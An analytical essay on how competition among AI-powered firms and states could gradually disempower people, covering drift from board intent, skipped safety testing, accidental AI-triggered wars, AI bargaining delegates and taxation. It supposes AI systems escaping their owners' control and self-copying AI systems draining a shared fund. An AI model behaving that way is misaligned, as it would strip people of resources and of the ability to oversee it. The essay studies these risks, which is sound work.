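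The story's weakest step is from producing a lot to producing nothing for people. Companies already compete to produce, and their shareholders still get paid. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would presumably notice that they were running out of food and buy farmland for them. So the story seems to depend on misaligned systems as well as competition.

However, competition could loosen a board's control over its company's AI. If meetings with the board slow the company down, the board may tell the AI to hold fewer. Suppose each round of unsupervised decisions preserves 99% of what the board wanted, and the errors all push in the same direction. After 100 rounds, only about 37% is left. If the errors were random, many would cancel out, so the danger is greatest where competition pushes every company the same way, for example towards growing at any cost.

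### Cutting safety to keep up

Competition can also make individual systems more dangerous. A leading model typically keeps its place for only about seven weeks, so a company that spent two more months on testing would usually lose the lead. Suppose skipping the tests earns the company $2 billion and raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost society $1 trillion, skipping the tests costs society $10 billion on average. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $1 billion, and it skips the tests to earn the $2 billion.

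Competition sometimes improves safety instead. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, so airlines have a strong reason to prevent crashes. AI companies face similar pressure over failures that customers notice and can trace to one supplier, but much less over harm to people who aren't their customers.

A company can also judge whether a model is safe enough to release by comparing it with competitors' models, as DeepSeek does with the strongest open-weight model. Each release by a rival then loosens DeepSeek's standard. If every company used this method, the least careful one would set the limit for all of them, except where fixed red lines applied.

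### War between AI-backed blocs

States or alliances that rely on AI could also end up in a war that none of them wants. In a scenario Critch calls a "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten to answer any attack with total destruction. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. In another version, people check the reports first, but they have orders to retaliate and see only what the faulty system shows them.

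People have sometimes done better than that. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess a warning of American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. If rivals could strike within seconds, a military would have a strong reason to take people like Petrov out of the decision.

More blocs mean more chances for a false alarm. If each bloc has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war, the chance of at least one such war over 50 years is about 10% with two blocs and 39% with ten. A dominant system would remove this risk, although an attempt to build one could provoke a war too.

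Blocs may also be tempted to spend less on their own people. Suppose a bloc that invests all its output grows by 30% a year, and growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on people. A bloc that spends a fifth of its output on its people every year grows by 24% a year, and after ten years a rival that invests everything is 1.6 times as large. If the bloc starts at a fifth but then keeps its people's standard of living fixed, supporting them takes less than 2% of output after ten years, and the rival is only about 1.2 times as large. So the pressure to neglect people is strongest at the start, unless food and land become more expensive as the economy grows.

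### What 2026 has shown so far

The clearest signs in 2026 come from software, where OpenAI's agents wrote fixes for Linux much faster than the maintainers could adopt them. Anyone worried about attackers has a reason to install such fixes before people review them. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face also relied on AI to read the agents' records.

These cases show the incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not that people have lost influence because of it. The Linux maintainers, for example, kept their authority. The evidence on safety is also ambiguous. OpenAI failed to isolate its agents, but a monopoly could have made the same mistake. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 even though it had competitors.

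Wages would not settle the question either. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on economists' simulations, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Healthy wages in 2026 would fit both that model and a future in which people keep their jobs. It would be better to track AI's share of output and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, as Kulveit and colleagues propose.

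*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and stop buying things, and any of these might slow progress. But this protection weakens as companies and governments come to need people less.

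### AI delegates and cheap bargaining

One reply is to give people their own AI delegates, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest would represent each person's interests and keep up with the speed of other AI systems. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines what such delegates could do in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if the costs of bargaining were low, a polluter and its neighbors could settle their dispute with a private deal.

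Suppose a delivery truck saves $4 by driving down a street where each of 100 households would accept 3 cents to put up with its fumes. The truck's agent can pay them $3, and everyone gains. If one household has a child with asthma and would want $5, the truck takes another route. Nobody would organize this negotiation over $4 today, but agents could finish it in a moment. Krier also expects agents to help weak groups, because 10,000 residents of a poor district could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly.

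Krier accepts that somebody first has to decide whether the truck may pollute or the households have a right to clean air, because that determines who pays. He also accepts that a poor farmer might sell such a right cheaply because he needs the cash. He would give everyone a basic agent through vouchers, like Sweden's school vouchers, and make some decisions by equal votes instead of money. The state would enforce contracts and prevent engineered pandemics.

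These measures would help people bargain well, but they wouldn't give them much wealth to bargain with. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a January 2026 post, notes that Coase's theorem alone does not address fair distribution. If people's share of wealth fell to a tenth of what it was, the share of money their agents could bid with would also fall to a tenth. Krier also expects many agents to descend from a few general models, so they could share a flaw that favors the wrong side. People would need a way to check their agents that did not rely on another copy of the same model.

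### Taxing and sharing the gains

Taxes could give people more to bargain with. In the example above, if people own half of all wealth and their wealth grows by only 3% a year, a government could hold their share at half by transferring 45% of each year's growth in total wealth to them. If it waited until people owned a tenth, it would need to transfer only 9%, because it would be protecting a smaller share.

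Redistribution can also weaken people's hold over the government, because people who depend on state payments can't threaten to stop cooperating as easily as taxpayers can. Rentier states suggest this danger is real, although Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. The reading group's summary of Bostrom quotes a proposal that may avoid part of the problem. The government would give each citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18 and limit its sale at first, so that people would live on property they owned instead of a payment that officials could stop.

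The rules would also have to settle who counts as a citizen. Bostrom warns that if new AI systems can claim resources from a common pool, their numbers will grow until the resources run out. Suppose 500 people and 500 AI systems share a fund equally, and the AI systems copy themselves so that their number doubles every month. After a year there are about two million of them, and the people's combined share has dropped from half to about 0.02%. Bostrom proposes requiring whoever creates a new system to provide its resources. Votes would need a similar rule.

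Many owners can also gain from a common tax. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concerns goods that many people value a little, such as ending poverty. If 1,000 people each value a $100 project at 50 cents, nobody would fund it alone, but a tax of 10 cents each would leave everyone better off. Forethought therefore favors spreading power widely but warns against highly fragmented government, because somebody has to collect the tax. Taxes on AI companies raise the same problem, because companies taxed heavily in one country can move to another, so countries would need an agreement or a common authority.

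### Whether a dominant system would keep people involved

A dominant system could also sideline people. A ruler with AI soldiers, officials and workers would need citizens as little as a group of competing companies would, and fewer rivals could object. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe starts when AI replaces people, which can happen with one system or many.

Competition makes it harder to reserve some jobs and decisions for people. An aligned dominant system, or a government that controlled one, could do so without losing ground to a rival. Competing companies or countries might all want to do the same but give up because each fears that the others won't. This added difficulty counts against a world of many systems even if every system obeys its owner. On the other hand, people who dislike how one country treats them can try to move to another. But countries have welcomed migrants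 largely because they needed workers, and AI may reduce that need.
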